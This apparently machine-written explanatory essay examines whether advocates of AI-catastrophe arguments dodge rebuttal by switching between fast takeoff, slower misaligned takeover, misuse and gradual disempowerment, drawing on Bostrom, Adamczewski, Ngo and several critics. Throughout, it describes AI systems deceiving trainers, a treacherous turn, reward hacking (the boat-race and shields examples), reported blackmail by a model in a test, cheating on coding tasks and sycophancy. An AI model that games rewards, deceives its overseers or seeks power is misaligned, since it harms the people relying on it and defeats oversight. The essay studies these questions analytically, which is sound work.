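# Do advocates of AI catastrophe arguments evade rebuttal by switching scenarios?

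## What exactly is the charge?

A growing number of philosophers, AI researchers and others argue that advanced artificial intelligence could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Some have in mind an AI system that very quickly becomes more capable than its makers, others a terrorist aided by a very capable AI, and others people gradually losing all say over their own institutions. Critics complain that whenever somebody answers one of these scenarios, its advocates switch to another, so nobody can ever refute the overall claim. Advocates reply that a conclusion can rest on several independent arguments and still hold if one of them fails.

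In an invented debate, an advocate, someone who argues that AI catastrophe is a serious prospect, puts the chance of it at 20 percent. The advocate argues that a system of roughly human ability could make itself vastly superhuman within days, before anyone could correct a mistake in its aims. A critic, someone who disputes the case for catastrophe, answers that better systems need chips, electricity and long training runs, all of which take time. The advocate eventually concedes this, but says that even if progress is slow, a small group could use AI to design a pathogen. The critic replies that having a recipe is a long way from running a laboratory, and that developers can block such requests. The advocate accepts this too, but says that even if nobody does anything malicious, companies and governments will hand one decision after another to machines until people no longer count for much.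 When the moderator asks for a final estimate, the advocate again says 20 percent.

Many listeners would feel that the advocate had cheated. It takes some work to say what the cheat was, or whether there was one.

### The routes

In this report, a "route" is a causal story in which advanced AI leads to catastrophe. There are many routes, and the boundaries between them are fuzzy, but four cover most of the dispute.

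The advocate's opening story was fast takeoff with a misaligned system. In a fast takeoff, AI goes from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman too quickly for anyone to correct mistakes. A misaligned system is one that pursues aims its makers did not intend. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the philosophical arguments by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, treats the two halves of this story separately. One is the hypothesis of rapid progress past human level. The other is the worry that a system with goals will seek power, because money, computing resources and not being switched off help with almost any goal.

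In a slower misaligned takeover, AI systems still have the wrong aims, but their rise doesn't depend on the sudden jump. Bales and colleagues point out that AI systems might gain power without being far more intelligent than humans. Software is easy to copy, so a large population of capable systems could cooperate, and people might give up power willingly, for example if a military gave AI control of its drones. Some systems might also look safe during development and become dangerous only after release.

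Misuse means people deliberately using AI to cause great harm. It can happen even when the system's aims are exactly those of its user. Bales and colleagues leave misuse out of their survey because they focus on risks intrinsic to certain kinds of AI system, but they avoid claiming that misuse is the smaller danger.

Another scenario is gradual erosion, usually called gradual disempowerment in academic work, in which humans slowly lose influence as AI takes over economic, political and cultural roles, with no single takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that present trends and incentives could lead to an existential catastrophe this way, without a sudden leap in capability or an overtly hostile system. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one version in which AI becomes capable enough for wide use, then displaces people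 from paid work, until they can no longer afford what they need to survive. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which is critical of such accounts, calls them a new class of scenario and contrasts them with conventional ones in which AI systems rapidly seize control.

An argument from several routes is disjunctive, meaning that its conclusion holds if at least one of the routes occurs. For example, an engineer might call a bridge unsafe because the cables may be corroded, the foundations undermined, or the deck overloaded. Showing that the cables are sound would not show that the bridge is safe. The total risk is the probability that at least one route leads to catastrophe. The advocate's 20 percent was an estimate of total risk, but each of the critic's rebuttals addressed a single route. This mismatch causes much of the bad feeling in the dispute, because the critic has done real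 work and sees nothing change, while the advocate thinks the critic has answered only part of the question.

### Three accusations

The complaint about switching runs together at least three accusations, and each has a different defendant: a person, a movement, or the claim itself.

The accusation against an individual advocate is that they stay just as confident after losing a reason for their view. To prove it, a critic needs to know the person's confidence before and after, and roughly how much the lost reason contributed to it. The invented exchange gives only the two confidence figures. If nearly all of the advocate's 20 percent came from fast takeoff, then giving up fast takeoff and still saying 20 percent is a serious failure. If fast takeoff contributed half a percentage point, the new figure would be 19.5 percent, which rounds to 20. The right revision also depends on how much the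 advocate conceded, since "that is less likely than I thought" calls for a smaller change than "that cannot happen". A bare percentage shows neither the reason's contribution nor the size of the concession, so the accusation is hard to prove even when it seems right.

People often make the same complaint by saying that the advocate has moved the goalposts. Moving the goalposts means changing what counts as a successful rebuttal after someone has given one, so it requires an earlier understanding of what would count. If the advocate had said "show me that takeoff will be slow and I will stop worrying", turning to misuse would clearly be moving the goalposts. The advocate said no such thing, but an understanding can be tacit. Someone who has talked only about fast takeoff for ten years has invited listeners to think that answering that scenario would settle the matter.

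The accusation against a movement is that it keeps its conclusion while its members' reasons change. One person's record of opinions is little help in judging this, because the critic needs to know who held which reasons and when, and whether the same people changed their reasons or new people joined. Suppose a hundred people worry about AI because of fast takeoff. Over a decade, critics persuade eighty of them, who leave, and eighty newcomers arrive who worry about misuse. The movement has the same size and conclusion as before, but nobody has kept the conclusion after giving up their reason for it. Even over a short period, quoting different advocates can make disagreement look like evasion. Bales and colleagues find little consensus about how likely catastrophe is: a small, vocal group takes extinction to be the default outcome, others think catastrophe is unlikely but worth preparing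 for, and some doubt that the risk is that significant.

That defence has limits, which are easiest to see in the literature on the motte-and-bailey. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel introduced the term in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005). A motte-and-bailey castle had a stone tower on a mound (the motte), which was dank but easy to defend, surrounded by pleasant land (the bailey) that was protected only by a ditch. In Shackel's analogy, the bailey is a position that its proponents want but can only lightly defend, and the motte is one they can defend well but do not much want. They retreat to the motte when critics press them hard and return to the bailey when the critics leave. Shackel's targets were postmodernist theories. He argued that Michel Foucault's remarks about truth and power sound radical but turn out to be mundane once one learns that by "truth" Foucault means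 a system of procedures for producing statements.

For AI, the bailey might be that a misaligned system will probably kill everyone within a few decades, and the motte that advanced AI could do great harm and deserves attention. Someone using a motte-and-bailey weakens the conclusion and later restores it, whereas the advocate in the invented exchange kept the same conclusion and changed the reasons. An advocate can do both, and the gradual erosion scenario is the place to check for this. If "catastrophe" meant everyone dying when the advocate first said 20 percent, but meant people losing their political influence by the end, the advocate switched reasons and also retreated to a weaker conclusion. This change is easy to miss because the standard definition of existential catastrophe covers both extinction and a permanent, drastic loss of prospects short of extinction. An advocate can prevent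 the suspicion by stating that definition at the start and giving a number for each outcome.

In a later post on the blog Practical Ethics, Shackel partly accepted the "different people said it" defence. He agreed that a fallacy is a single bad argument, so remarks by different people do not add up to one. But a motte-and-bailey is a doctrine, a body of propositions, and anyone who declares adherence to it can be criticised for it, including believers who advance the bold part while colleagues defend the modest part. A critic of the AI movement therefore has to show that there is a shared doctrine. "AI catastrophe is a serious prospect" is a rather thin one, since a person worried about engineered pathogens and a person worried about machine takeover may have little else in common. The criticism is stronger where people use evidence for one route to catastrophe to raise alarm about another.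 This comes close to what Shackel calls the basic fallacy such a doctrine makes available, which is offering arguments for the motte as if they were arguments for the bailey.

Shackel also wrote that the diagnosis is invariably fatal to a doctrine. That seems too strong, because many respectable fields have a safe core surrounded by bolder conjectures, and he counts that structure as enough to make a doctrine a possible case. Switching back and forth between the core and the conjectures is what should count against a doctrine. Showing this requires evidence that people returned to the bold claim after the criticism eased, which a single debate cannot provide.

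The remaining accusation is that the claim itself is unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation would contradict it. The philosopher Karl Popper made falsifiability the mark of a scientific theory. Testing this accusation doesn't require a record of what advocates have said over the years, only an examination of what could count against the claim as it stands. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part in a survey on AI risk, made roughly this complaint in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He said the survey speculated about human extinction "without specifying by which mechanism". Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, answered that it matters whether most AI researchers regard existential risk as a concern. Both have a point. A question about total risk leaves out the mechanism on purpose, but a bare assertion that AI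 will somehow end in disaster gives critics no step to check. The invented advocate has a better defense here than on the other counts, because the critic could argue about each of the three mechanisms the advocate named. That defense would weaken if the advocate always had another mechanism to add.

*Bad Arguments* (Arp, Barbone and Bruce, 2019), a handbook of a hundred fallacies, lists moving the goalposts under fallacies of relevance and unfalsifiability under fallacies of presumption. It is right to separate them, because any of the accusations can be true while the others are false. The movement with eighty newcomers kept its conclusion while its reasons changed, though every member was honest and every route was testable. An advocate who loses his main argument might keep his estimate at 20 percent out of pride, while his colleagues lower theirs and the route he switches to makes precise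 predictions. He would be evading rebuttal, but his colleagues would not, and the claim would still be testable. Someone who has said for thirty years, always for the same reason, that machines will ruin us in some way at some time has never switched arguments, but no observation could contradict him.

In practice, critics use evidence for one accusation to support another that it doesn't establish. They treat one stubborn person's interview as proof that a movement is dishonest, and the movement's change of emphasis as proof that its claim is untestable.

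### A new route or a repaired one

An advocate can also respond to criticism by revising a scenario instead of switching to another. For example, one worry is that an AI system will do what it was told rather than what its makers meant. Bales and colleagues illustrate this with King Midas, whose wish was granted literally. A critic might reply that current systems understand well what people mean. The advocate might then say that the danger lies in the aims a system picks up in training, and that understanding was never the problem.

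Bales and colleagues describe two ways that can happen. First, the designers may reward the wrong thing. One system, rewarded for points in a boat-racing game, steered in circles collecting points instead of racing. Second, the reward may be fine, but the system may still learn an aim that matches it only under training conditions. In an experiment they cite, a system learned to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters, and it picked up shields because they helped against the monsters. It kept collecting shields when it was put into an environment with no monsters. A critic who responds to the first problem by proposing better rewards has not addressed the second.

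Whether an advocate who moves from Midas to the shields is dodging depends on whether the revised version has independent support. The shields come with their own experiment, which gives some reason to believe the new version besides the fact that it escapes the objection. But the experiment is small, and superfluous shields are far from a takeover. A revision whose only merit is that it avoids the last rebuttal is ad hoc, and each such revision should make the route less credible, particularly if the new version predicts less than the old one.

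When an advocate switches to a different route to catastrophe, the questions to ask are how likely that route was all along and whether it depended on anything the critic has just refuted. Misuse does not require a misaligned system, so even an excellent argument that systems will share their makers' aims does not rebut it, and such systems might even be more useful to malicious makers. An argument against a fast misaligned takeover also rebuts a slower one if it was about the systems' aims, but not if it was about speed.

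Critics and advocates will not always agree on which kind of shift has occurred. When an argument moves from a fast takeover to a slow one, a critic sees a repair that drops the claim about speed because someone objected to it. An advocate sees a separate possibility, since easy copying and willing handovers of power never depended on speed. Gradual erosion is also hard to separate cleanly from sudden catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes small disruptions that weaken society until a critical event sets off the catastrophe, while *Gradual Disempowerment* emphasizes the slow loss of influence. Dividing the routes more finely lets a critic count more switches and an advocate count more independent supports.

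### If the charge succeeded

AI might still cause a catastrophe even if the critic proves that this advocate clings to a number, that the movement has swapped its reasons, and that the claim as usually worded rules nothing out. As Fallacy Files' *Bad Reasons Fallacy* puts it, people can give bad arguments for true statements, and a bad argument does not mean that no good one exists. Concluding that a claim is false because someone argued for it fallaciously is an error called the argument from fallacy, which has its own chapter in *Bad Arguments*.

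Fallacy Files allows an exception where one side carries the burden of proof. In a criminal trial, the jury should find the defendant not guilty if all of the prosecution's arguments fail. Some critics will say that people who want costly restrictions on AI carry a similar burden, and for policy decisions they may be right. But an acquittal only determines what the court may do to the defendant, who may still have committed the crime. The jury also has to reject every argument before it acquits, so a critic who relies on the exception still has to refute each route to catastrophe, which the complaint about switching seemed to make unnecessary.

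The charge can fairly damage trust in advocates. Most people cannot assess these routes themselves, so they treat an informed advocate's estimate of 20 percent as evidence. If the advocate would have said 20 percent whatever the critic had shown, the estimate is not evidence about AI, and those listeners should stop relying on it. They would then have to examine the routes themselves or find someone who changes their estimate when a critic makes a good case.

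## Who makes the charge, and what is its strongest form?

Critics who have made this charge in writing differ on whom they accuse and of what. Some object mainly to one theory of misalignment and hardly mention other routes to catastrophe. Others think a whole movement has kept its views despite years of contrary evidence. At least one suspects advocates of quietly replacing the threat they believe in with one that lawmakers find easier to accept.

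### No single text to answer

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) write in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that they want to answer people who warn of AI catastrophe, but can find no standard argument or text that those people share. They choose *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as the closest thing to a canonical case. They had hoped the book would set out premises, but they find parables instead. One of its three parts is a story about a fictional AI named Sable.

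The three critics founded Mechanize, an AI company, and they open their essay by noting that people accuse them of destroying the world through their work. They have an obvious interest in readers not believing the book, which is a reason to check their account of it. Readers can still judge their argument about falsifiability on its merits.

Some advocates concede that warnings of extreme risk have typically come without systematic arguments. The philosopher Leonard Dung does so in *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, then supplies an argument that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Three of its four main premises are that building an AI capable of this is practically possible by then, that incentives and failures of coordination mean somebody will build it if they can, and that giving such a system the right aims looks like a hard technical problem.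 A critic who expects governments to coordinate, or who thinks the technical problem is easier than it looks, can say which premise they reject.

AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out a basic case for catastrophe and then lists the gaps in it. The case includes a sudden version, in which AI systems gain control through scheming or rapid self-improvement, and a gradual one, in which they accumulate power and resources. A critic who refuted the sudden version and then heard the gradual one could not call that a switch, since both were there from the start. But it also warns that somebody may already have filled any of these gaps somewhere in countless other writings, which is close to the Mechanize complaint.

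Lacking a canonical text is not a serious fault in itself. No single book makes the case that smoking is harmful, but a sceptic can find out which studies the conclusion rests on and what would follow if one of them were wrong. *A List of Lethalities*, Yudkowsky's long catalogue of reasons for pessimism, makes this much harder. *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak* complains that the catalogue makes no attempt to arrange its claims into one argument. A critic can refute an item without anybody being able to say how that affects the conclusion.

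The same essay puts the weak arguments in a second group. They run roughly "AI will be powerful, and powerful systems can do unpredictable things". The writer gives them a little weight as a group, because they are not independent of one another. The writer puts the chance of doom at 2 to 20 percent and calls that very low. The advocate in the invented debate refused to give up the same 20 percent figure.

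### A theory that fits whatever happens

In the Mechanize essay, Barnett and colleagues mainly argue that one narrow claim is unfalsifiable. As they describe it, Yudkowsky and Soares hold that systems trained by anything like present methods will have preferences alien to ours and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. The essay does not discuss misuse or gradual erosion. Barnett and colleagues say it would be unreasonable to demand to see a hostile superintelligence before believing in one. They want the theory to make testable predictions about earlier and weaker systems, and they say that without such predictions it is "functionally unfalsifiable".

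Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence from present systems. An online appendix to their book lists six kinds of case, including blackmail by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4, another model's cheating on coding tasks, antisemitic outbursts from the chatbot Grok, and an update that made ChatGPT extremely sycophantic. They say a theory of alien drives predicts such behaviour. Barnett and colleagues answer that every item is distinctly human, so the list supports the opposite conclusion. They add that such behaviour is rare, and that users almost never catch an AI plotting to kill everyone, which is the behaviour they think the theory most naturally predicts.

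This fits poorly with the essay's title. If cheating and flattery are evidence for "human drives" over "alien drives", then the alien theory implies something about how present systems behave, and observations can count against it. The critics also attack one of its steps directly, which shows that the theory can be disputed, whether or not they are right. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution, which produced creatures with tastes nobody could have predicted. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can adjust only the genome, whereas training adjusts every parameter of the network that produces the behaviour, so the result should follow the training much more closely.

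Barnett and colleagues have a better complaint about how the theorists treat new evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares were writing about AI long before language models existed, and the critics say they did not foresee that systems with today's command of language would be so easy to make friendly. When that happened, they said their theory had allowed for it all along. The critics leave open whether the two reinterpret their old claims or the old claims were too vague to exclude anything, and say the result is the same. That may be true for the theory's standing, but to show that the two men reinterpreted their claims, the essay would need to quote an earlier passage that ruled out what later happened, and it quotes none.

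Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly statements from AI systems are weak evidence about what goes on inside them, because developers trained the systems until they made such statements. The critics compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. Most imaginable motives for sharing cookies may not be generous, they say, but the suspicion is silly without some specific sign of malice. The comparison is a little unfair, because the colleague was not trained to bring cookies, whereas training that rewards friendly answers will produce them under either theory. By the same reasoning, misbehaviour that survives training is more informative than good behaviour, and the appendix is right to dwell on it. But the theorists cannot count blackmail in a test as support and give no weight to a run of tests without it.

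One reader of Barnett and colleagues raised two further objections. The first was that some dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving one's trainers, may not appear until systems are very capable, so its absence from weaker ones shows little. The second was that when researchers do produce the behaviour in an experiment, people dismiss the experiment as a toy. In that case the critics would be moving the goalposts, by asking for a demonstration and then, when they get one, saying the behaviour should have arisen naturally. The complaint is fair against anyone who had asked only whether the behaviour was possible, but not against a critic who had asked how likely it was in ordinary use, which the experiment doesn't show.

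Another reader called alien preferences a red herring. The reader thought a human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous, simply because that person would want things that others do not, probably selfish things. This revision ought to make a critic wary, because it treats both alien and human-like misbehaviour as signs of danger, whereas human-like misbehaviour was at least awkward for the original theory. Still, the revision has support independent of the objection, since many people with ordinary human motives have done terrible things once they had power. The reader also knew that Yudkowsky and Soares had not argued this, so it is not evidence of how they respond to criticism.

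Barnett had asked MIRI for predictions before, in a comment on the communications strategy it announced in 2024. Several people there seemed to put the chance of doom this century above 80 percent unless there was a global pause, while he put it below 20 percent. He thought that anyone whose model of the world supported such confidence should be able to use it to predict something new about the years before the disaster. Yudkowsky holds that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. His side's favourite example is that an amateur playing Stockfish, a very strong chess program, cannot predict its moves but can predict losing to it. Barnett replied that the chess example relies on assumptions nobody has established for AI, such as that there are two sides, that one side's gain is the other's loss, and that the machine wants to win.

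Another participant in that exchange made a more moderate demand, arguing that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth need not know its colour but should be able to say where it will appear as it approaches. A defender of MIRI replied that the core worries remained and, more importantly, that there were other disastrous scenarios, involving systems more like present ones and no single machine taking over. Critics complain about this kind of reply, though Barnett had asked about predictions and had not accused anyone of changing the subject.

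The Mechanize essay comes nearest to the charge of switching when it discusses speed. Yudkowsky and Soares say engineers will get only one try, because they can test their methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and those methods must then work on systems that could. Barnett and colleagues see no reason for a sharp line between the two kinds of system. They point to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut off but which could not easily take over the world either, and expect AI systems to spend a long time in that middle range while people find and fix their faults. They also credit this trial and correction with making each generation of language models more controllable than the last.

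The book's appendix answers the objection that progress may be slow by comparing AI to dragons. It argues that anyone who tries to enslave hostile dragons will get roasted once the dragons grow up, however fast they grow. A critic could fairly accuse someone of evasion if they had rested the case on speed for years and then switched to this argument. Barnett and colleagues do not make that accusation. They object that nobody has ever raised a dragon, so nobody knows whether slow growth would help. They are right to press this point, because the analogy assumes that nothing the keepers learn from young dragons will help with adult ones.

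### Estimates that did not fall

*Against Doom & Pause AI*, a 2026 essay by the pseudonymous writer SE Gyges, comes much closer to the charge of switching. Gyges thinks AI is dangerous in roughly the way that physics and biology are, perhaps more so, but argues against people who say that sufficiently advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone and that the only rational response is to ban it. The essay is largely an annotated reading list, but at the end Gyges accuses these advocates of leaving their estimates of the risk unchanged after two developments that, in Gyges's view, should have lowered them.

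Before 2022, much of the discussion was about "FOOM", slang for an extremely fast takeoff, and Yudkowsky wrote of "a brain in a box in a basement" outstripping human society. Modern systems need so much hardware and electricity that nobody could train one in a basement. Gyges counts a few dozen sites where something could go catastrophically wrong, and in practice about five companies, rather than thousands of sites. Anyone who was worried partly because an AI might be built in a basement should now be less worried.

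The other development concerns human values. Ten years ago, nobody could convey to a computer what people's words mean and what they actually want. Gyges says that people now can, and calls this a paradigm shift. Because neither development changed the advocates' position, Gyges infers that the position was never based on evidence and "that the goalposts will always move".

In these few lines, the essay moves quickly through all three accusations: advocates as a group have not changed their view, their thesis states no conditions under which it would be false, and so individual advocates will evade whatever comes next. The other two accusations depend on the first, which Gyges supports only with the remark that "team doom" has "seemingly" not changed any of its opinions. Lawfare's review of the book by Yudkowsky and Soares offers some outside support, but only for one unusually pessimistic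 advocate. It observed that Yudkowsky's pessimism had remained stable since 2022 although much had changed in AI.

The reading list includes people who did change their minds. Gyges recommends the blog of Beren Millidge, who says his views shifted a lot over six months, towards thinking that aligning systems like current language models is fairly straightforward. The list also includes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Gyges calls a sort of grandfather of the worry and who now emphasises the lives that could be lost by never building superintelligence. People who become less worried tend to stop counting as members of team doom, so the team will always look as if its members never change their minds.

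Even one person's estimate can stay the same after honest revisions. Suppose somebody put the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent in 2015, took off five points when the basement scenario became implausible, and added five because AI was improving faster than expected. The estimate would still be 20 percent, although the person had responded to evidence twice. Because anyone can claim that "other things got worse", a person who uses this defence has to name the bad news and say when it arrived.

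On values, advocates can reply, as in the King Midas example, that understanding was never the problem, and they made this point before language models arrived. *Varieties of doom*, a November 2025 essay that is itself hard on the advocates, quotes Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which an AI may well realise that its programmers meant something else and pursue the literal goal anyway. The essay makes a fair point about timing, though. Today's systems understand people's instructions well before they are superintelligent, so their makers can use that understanding while they still control the systems. Anyone who expected understanding to come too late to be useful should therefore have lowered their estimate of the risk.

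Some readers who replied to Gyges conceded a technical point but stayed worried. One agreed that the standard story was no longer a brain in a basement, but thought a race between companies would still end in disaster because nobody yet knew how to align the systems they were building. Another feared that people could solve alignment but would not because of the race. A third compared Gyges to someone showing that engineers could build a large bridge successfully on the first attempt, when the worry is that rival teams with tight budgets and deadlines will probably make a mistake.

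In these replies, readers seem to accept a rebuttal but keep their conclusion, as Gyges predicted. Yet the appeal to racing is part of the misaligned takeover scenario rather than a new route, because it gives a reason why people might fail to use a solution that exists. Accepting the rebuttal should make someone who used to say that alignment was impossible sound less confident, but not necessarily someone who always thought haste was the main problem. The replies do not show which view the readers had held, and none gave both an earlier and a later estimate. Readers whom Gyges had persuaded would also have had less reason to write in.

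On this point the two sides are closer than either admits. The essay expresses Gyges's doubt that society can make good collective decisions about AI research, but treats this as a human problem rather than a fundamental fault of the technology. Readers who fear a race expect human problems like this one to cause the catastrophe. They respond as if the essay were about whether AI will end badly, when Gyges was addressing whether a bad end is inevitable.

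One participant accused people worried about AI catastrophe of moving the goalposts, arguing that when someone rebuts the claim that extinction is certain, it is no answer to say that extinction is possible or a dystopia probable. That is right about anyone who had claimed certainty. But others said they never had, and even Yudkowsky has said only that everyone's death is the most likely result of building superhuman AI in anything like present circumstances.

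Gyges is clearer than most about what would support the other side. The essay's arguments are meant to overlap as little as possible, so the failure of any one would considerably strengthen the case for doom. Gyges identifies the weakest as the claim that AI will keep needing enormous amounts of energy. One reader challenged that claim, arguing that the human brain reaches general intelligence on at most about 10^24 basic operations over thirty years, so better algorithms might need far less computation than today's do. Gyges already allows that such efficiency is plausible and that it would revive the worry about systems growing quickly.

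The list opens with an essay by another pseudonymous writer, 1a3orn, on undefeatable arguments for AI doom. According to Gyges, 1a3orn thinks people believe in inevitable doom more because it is a compelling meme than because any particular argument convinced them. Gyges also says 1a3orn makes a good case that having many arguments is no merit. This accusation against a movement is hard to prove from outside, because a person who believes for bad reasons and a person with several good ones will both keep believing when one argument fails. Advocates can agree that the number of arguments doesn't matter and still say that their independence matters a lot. They might add that sceptics also collect arguments, and that Gyges's list has more than a dozen links.

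### A silent change of threat

*Varieties of doom* makes a more specific allegation of switching, though its writer is not much of an optimist. The writer used to put the chance of doom at 12 percent in private, and thinks the most likely future is a shrinking human population as machines become cheaper than people for both work and war. The essay divides "doom" into seven layers, ranging from the misery of being outclassed by machines at everything to extinction and worse. One layer is the "paperclipper", an AI that converts everything within reach into something worthless because its goal happens to require it. The writer argues that people who stop believing in one layer shift their anxiety to another, and that this is much of why discussion so rarely changes anyone's mind.

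The writer calls this a "seven way motte-and-bailey" and leaves open whether it is subconscious. The label fits a retreat from claiming that humans will die out to claiming that they will become useless, but not a switch between two extinction scenarios. Humans die out whether a successor species or a paperclipper kills them, even if the writer sees a large moral difference in what comes afterwards.

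*Varieties of doom* makes a harsher charge about what Michael Nielsen has called a recipe for ruin, a technology that could destroy civilisation once somebody works out how to make it. The paper considers such recipes much more plausible than the paperclipper, and says that a lot of advocacy has "silently switched" to them while keeping the paperclipper as an unstated assumption. Recipes for ruin are easier to explain to officials, who already regulate weapons. The paper does not accept that bioweapons are anybody's real reason for worry, and says that people around MIRI adopted the concern because it sounds frightening to lawmakers.

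That would be serious if true, but the essay offers no evidence about anyone's motives and identifies no advocate who gave one reason in private and another in public. The change was also an improvement by the writer's own account. The writer considers engineered organisms the most likely cause of ruin, warns that nobody has a response to a bacterium built from mirror-image molecules and released into the sea, and puts the paperclipper below 1 percent. People who notice that one of their arguments is much better than another ought to lead with the better one.

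The silence could still mislead people about policy. Somebody who fears engineered pathogens might want laboratories to screen their orders for dangerous DNA, while somebody who fears a machine takeover may want companies to stop training larger models. An advocate who wants to stop the training because of a takeover, but talks to legislators only about pathogens, is using evidence of one danger to win a policy meant to prevent another. A single figure for total risk makes this easier, because it does not show which danger a policy is supposed to prevent. The same essay gives the example of somebody in 1900 who puts the chance of disaster from the greenhouse effect at 20 percent. That person could reasonably oppose a ban on machines that emit carbon dioxide, but would look like a maniac in any debate where the number was treated as settling the question.

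### The charge in premises

None of these critics sets out the charge step by step. The version below combines the best points from each.

1. Refuting a route takes a critic a lot of work.
2. Proposing another route takes an advocate very little.
3. Advocates have not said how much each route contributes to the total risk, or what finding would bring the total down.
4. When critics refute a route, advocates turn to another and leave the total about where it was.
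5. So the claim would have survived criticism whether it was true or false.
6. So its survival is no evidence that it is true.

Suppose a listener thinks the claim has a 20 percent chance of being true, and that a true claim of this kind would survive ten years of criticism nine times in ten, and a false one three times in ten. Learning that the claim survived then triples the odds (0.9 divided by 0.3), from 1 to 4 to 3 to 4, which raises the probability to about 43 percent. But if advocates always have another route to catastrophe ready and never lower their overall probability, the claim will survive whether it is true or false. Its survival is then no evidence, and the listener should have stayed at 20 percent. This form of the charge undercuts only the increase to 43 percent and doesn't challenge the original reasons for the 20 percent.

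This version of the charge assumes nothing about anyone's honesty, which makes it stronger than the versions that depend on memes or hidden motives. It also doesn't require any single route to catastrophe to be untestable, so an advocate can't answer it by pointing to a route that yields good predictions.

The first two premises are true but incomplete. Barnett and colleagues had to extract premises from a book full of parables, while a reader of Gyges could restore the threat with a sentence about racing. But a route to catastrophe is easier to propose than to support, and a critic may ignore one that comes with no support. Part of the imbalance also comes from the subject. Listing the ways a bridge might fall takes an afternoon, while checking the cables takes weeks, even when the person who wrote the list is sincere. Optimists can also make claims that take little effort, such as that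 companies will fix problems as they arise.

The third premise is too strong if it covers all advocates. Dung gives a date and premises that a critic could refute, at least for the route he defends. The estimate that Barnett attributed to people at MIRI was conditional on there being no global pause, so a pause would lower it. But that condition concerns policy, so a critic who shows that some technical problem is easier than MIRI thought can't use it to work out how far the estimate should fall.

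The fourth premise is a claim about what people did. Gyges makes it about a whole team and *Varieties of doom* makes it about "a lot of advocacy", but neither gives a named advocate's estimates from before and after a switch between scenarios. Someone who drops fast takeoff, takes up misuse and cuts their estimate from 20 percent to 12 percent would be a counterexample.

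## Have the arguments for AI catastrophe changed?

The arguments have changed, and people who worry about AI were among the first to say so. In 2014 the best-known argument for catastrophe concerned a single misaligned system that suddenly gains a large lead over everyone else. By 2019 many people in the field were giving quite different reasons for worry. That alone doesn't show that anyone evaded a rebuttal. A critic also has to find out whether the same people changed their reasons, and whether the newer scenarios appeared only after the older one had met strong objections.

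### What people took out of the 2014 argument

*A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) described the change from inside the field. Adamczewski did the work at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom led, and found three features in the argument of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014): misalignment is the source of the danger, one AI system's abilities jump suddenly, and an existential catastrophe is therefore likely.

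The argument relies heavily on the jump, which lets one system get so far ahead of all the others that nobody can stop it. Bostrom calls this a decisive strategic advantage. The jump also leaves engineers no chance to learn by trial and error, and it allows for a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to pursue its real aims openly. If abilities grew gradually, weaker systems with bad aims would presumably try to deceive their makers too early and be caught.

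Two readers of the book, both going from memory, disagree about whether it relies on the jump. One remembered it as claiming only that progress would be extremely fast once AI could do everything humans can. The other thought it did rely on a jump. This reader recalled that one chapter covered a world with several competing AI powers and the rest of the book covered one team gaining control, which seemed impossible unless that team surged ahead.

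Paul Christiano and Katja Grace, who also worry about misalignment, dropped the assumption of a sudden jump in AI capability. They think companies and governments could use misaligned systems throughout the economy, and human values would gradually stop shaping what happens. Their scenario requires AI systems to be far more capable than people but, unlike Bostrom's, doesn't require the best system to be far ahead of the next best.

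A researcher who summarised Adamczewski's post for colleagues was not satisfied with the objection that people would notice misalignment and fix it while the systems were still weak. A fault can be easy to see but hard to fix, and people may keep a slightly misaligned system because it is still useful. Another reader imagined decades of worsening accidents, with some countries banning the research and others speeding it up in the hope that smarter systems would help with the problem, until one accident was too big to recover from. This reader felt confident only that a takeoff lasting 200 years would be slow enough. Proving that takeoff will last ten years would therefore do little to answer this reader, who should explain why ten years of warnings would not be enough. The story of the accidents begins to explain this, but it assumes that people keep failing to learn from them.

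Other people proposed risks unrelated to misalignment. Adamczewski discusses misuse, a greater chance of war between great powers, and competition that gradually erodes what people value. None of these depends crucially on a jump. He thought advocates had argued for them in less detail than Bostrom had for his scenario, and that the harms would rarely be existential. To him, even Christiano and Grace seemed undecided about whether their own scenario counted as an existential risk.

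The conclusion changed along with the reasons, though the recommendation to work on AI stayed the same. Bostrom argued that catastrophe was likely, while several of the later arguments support only the claim that AI could do serious harm and deserves attention. An advocate does nothing wrong by adopting the later arguments and saying openly that they support a smaller claim, but adopting them while still talking about likely extinction is a motte-and-bailey.

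Adamczewski often could not tell which argument motivated which people, and he asked them to say. One of his readers suspected that many who had worried about a sudden jump gave it less than an even chance, perhaps much less, but thought it worth preparing for anyway. Someone who had put the chance at one in ten would have less to retract than a reader of *Superintelligence* might expect.

### Six arguments for one conclusion

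Four months before Adamczewski's post, the researcher Richard Ngo attended a conference on beneficial AI and noticed how much people's reasons for being there varied. He had previously seen the different arguments as aspects of one idea. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, Ngo (2019) counted at least six, which he called distinct because a person could believe any one of them without believing the rest.

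1. *Maximisers are dangerous.* A superintelligent AI will pursue some goal as hard as it can, and nobody can write down a goal that captures everything people value. The AI will also improve too quickly for anyone to correct it. Ngo describes this as the main thesis of Yudkowsky and Bostrom when they founded the field.
2. *Target loading.* Even if people knew exactly what they wanted an AI to do, they would not know how to build one that tries to do it. Ngo compares this to evolution, as Yudkowsky and Soares later did.
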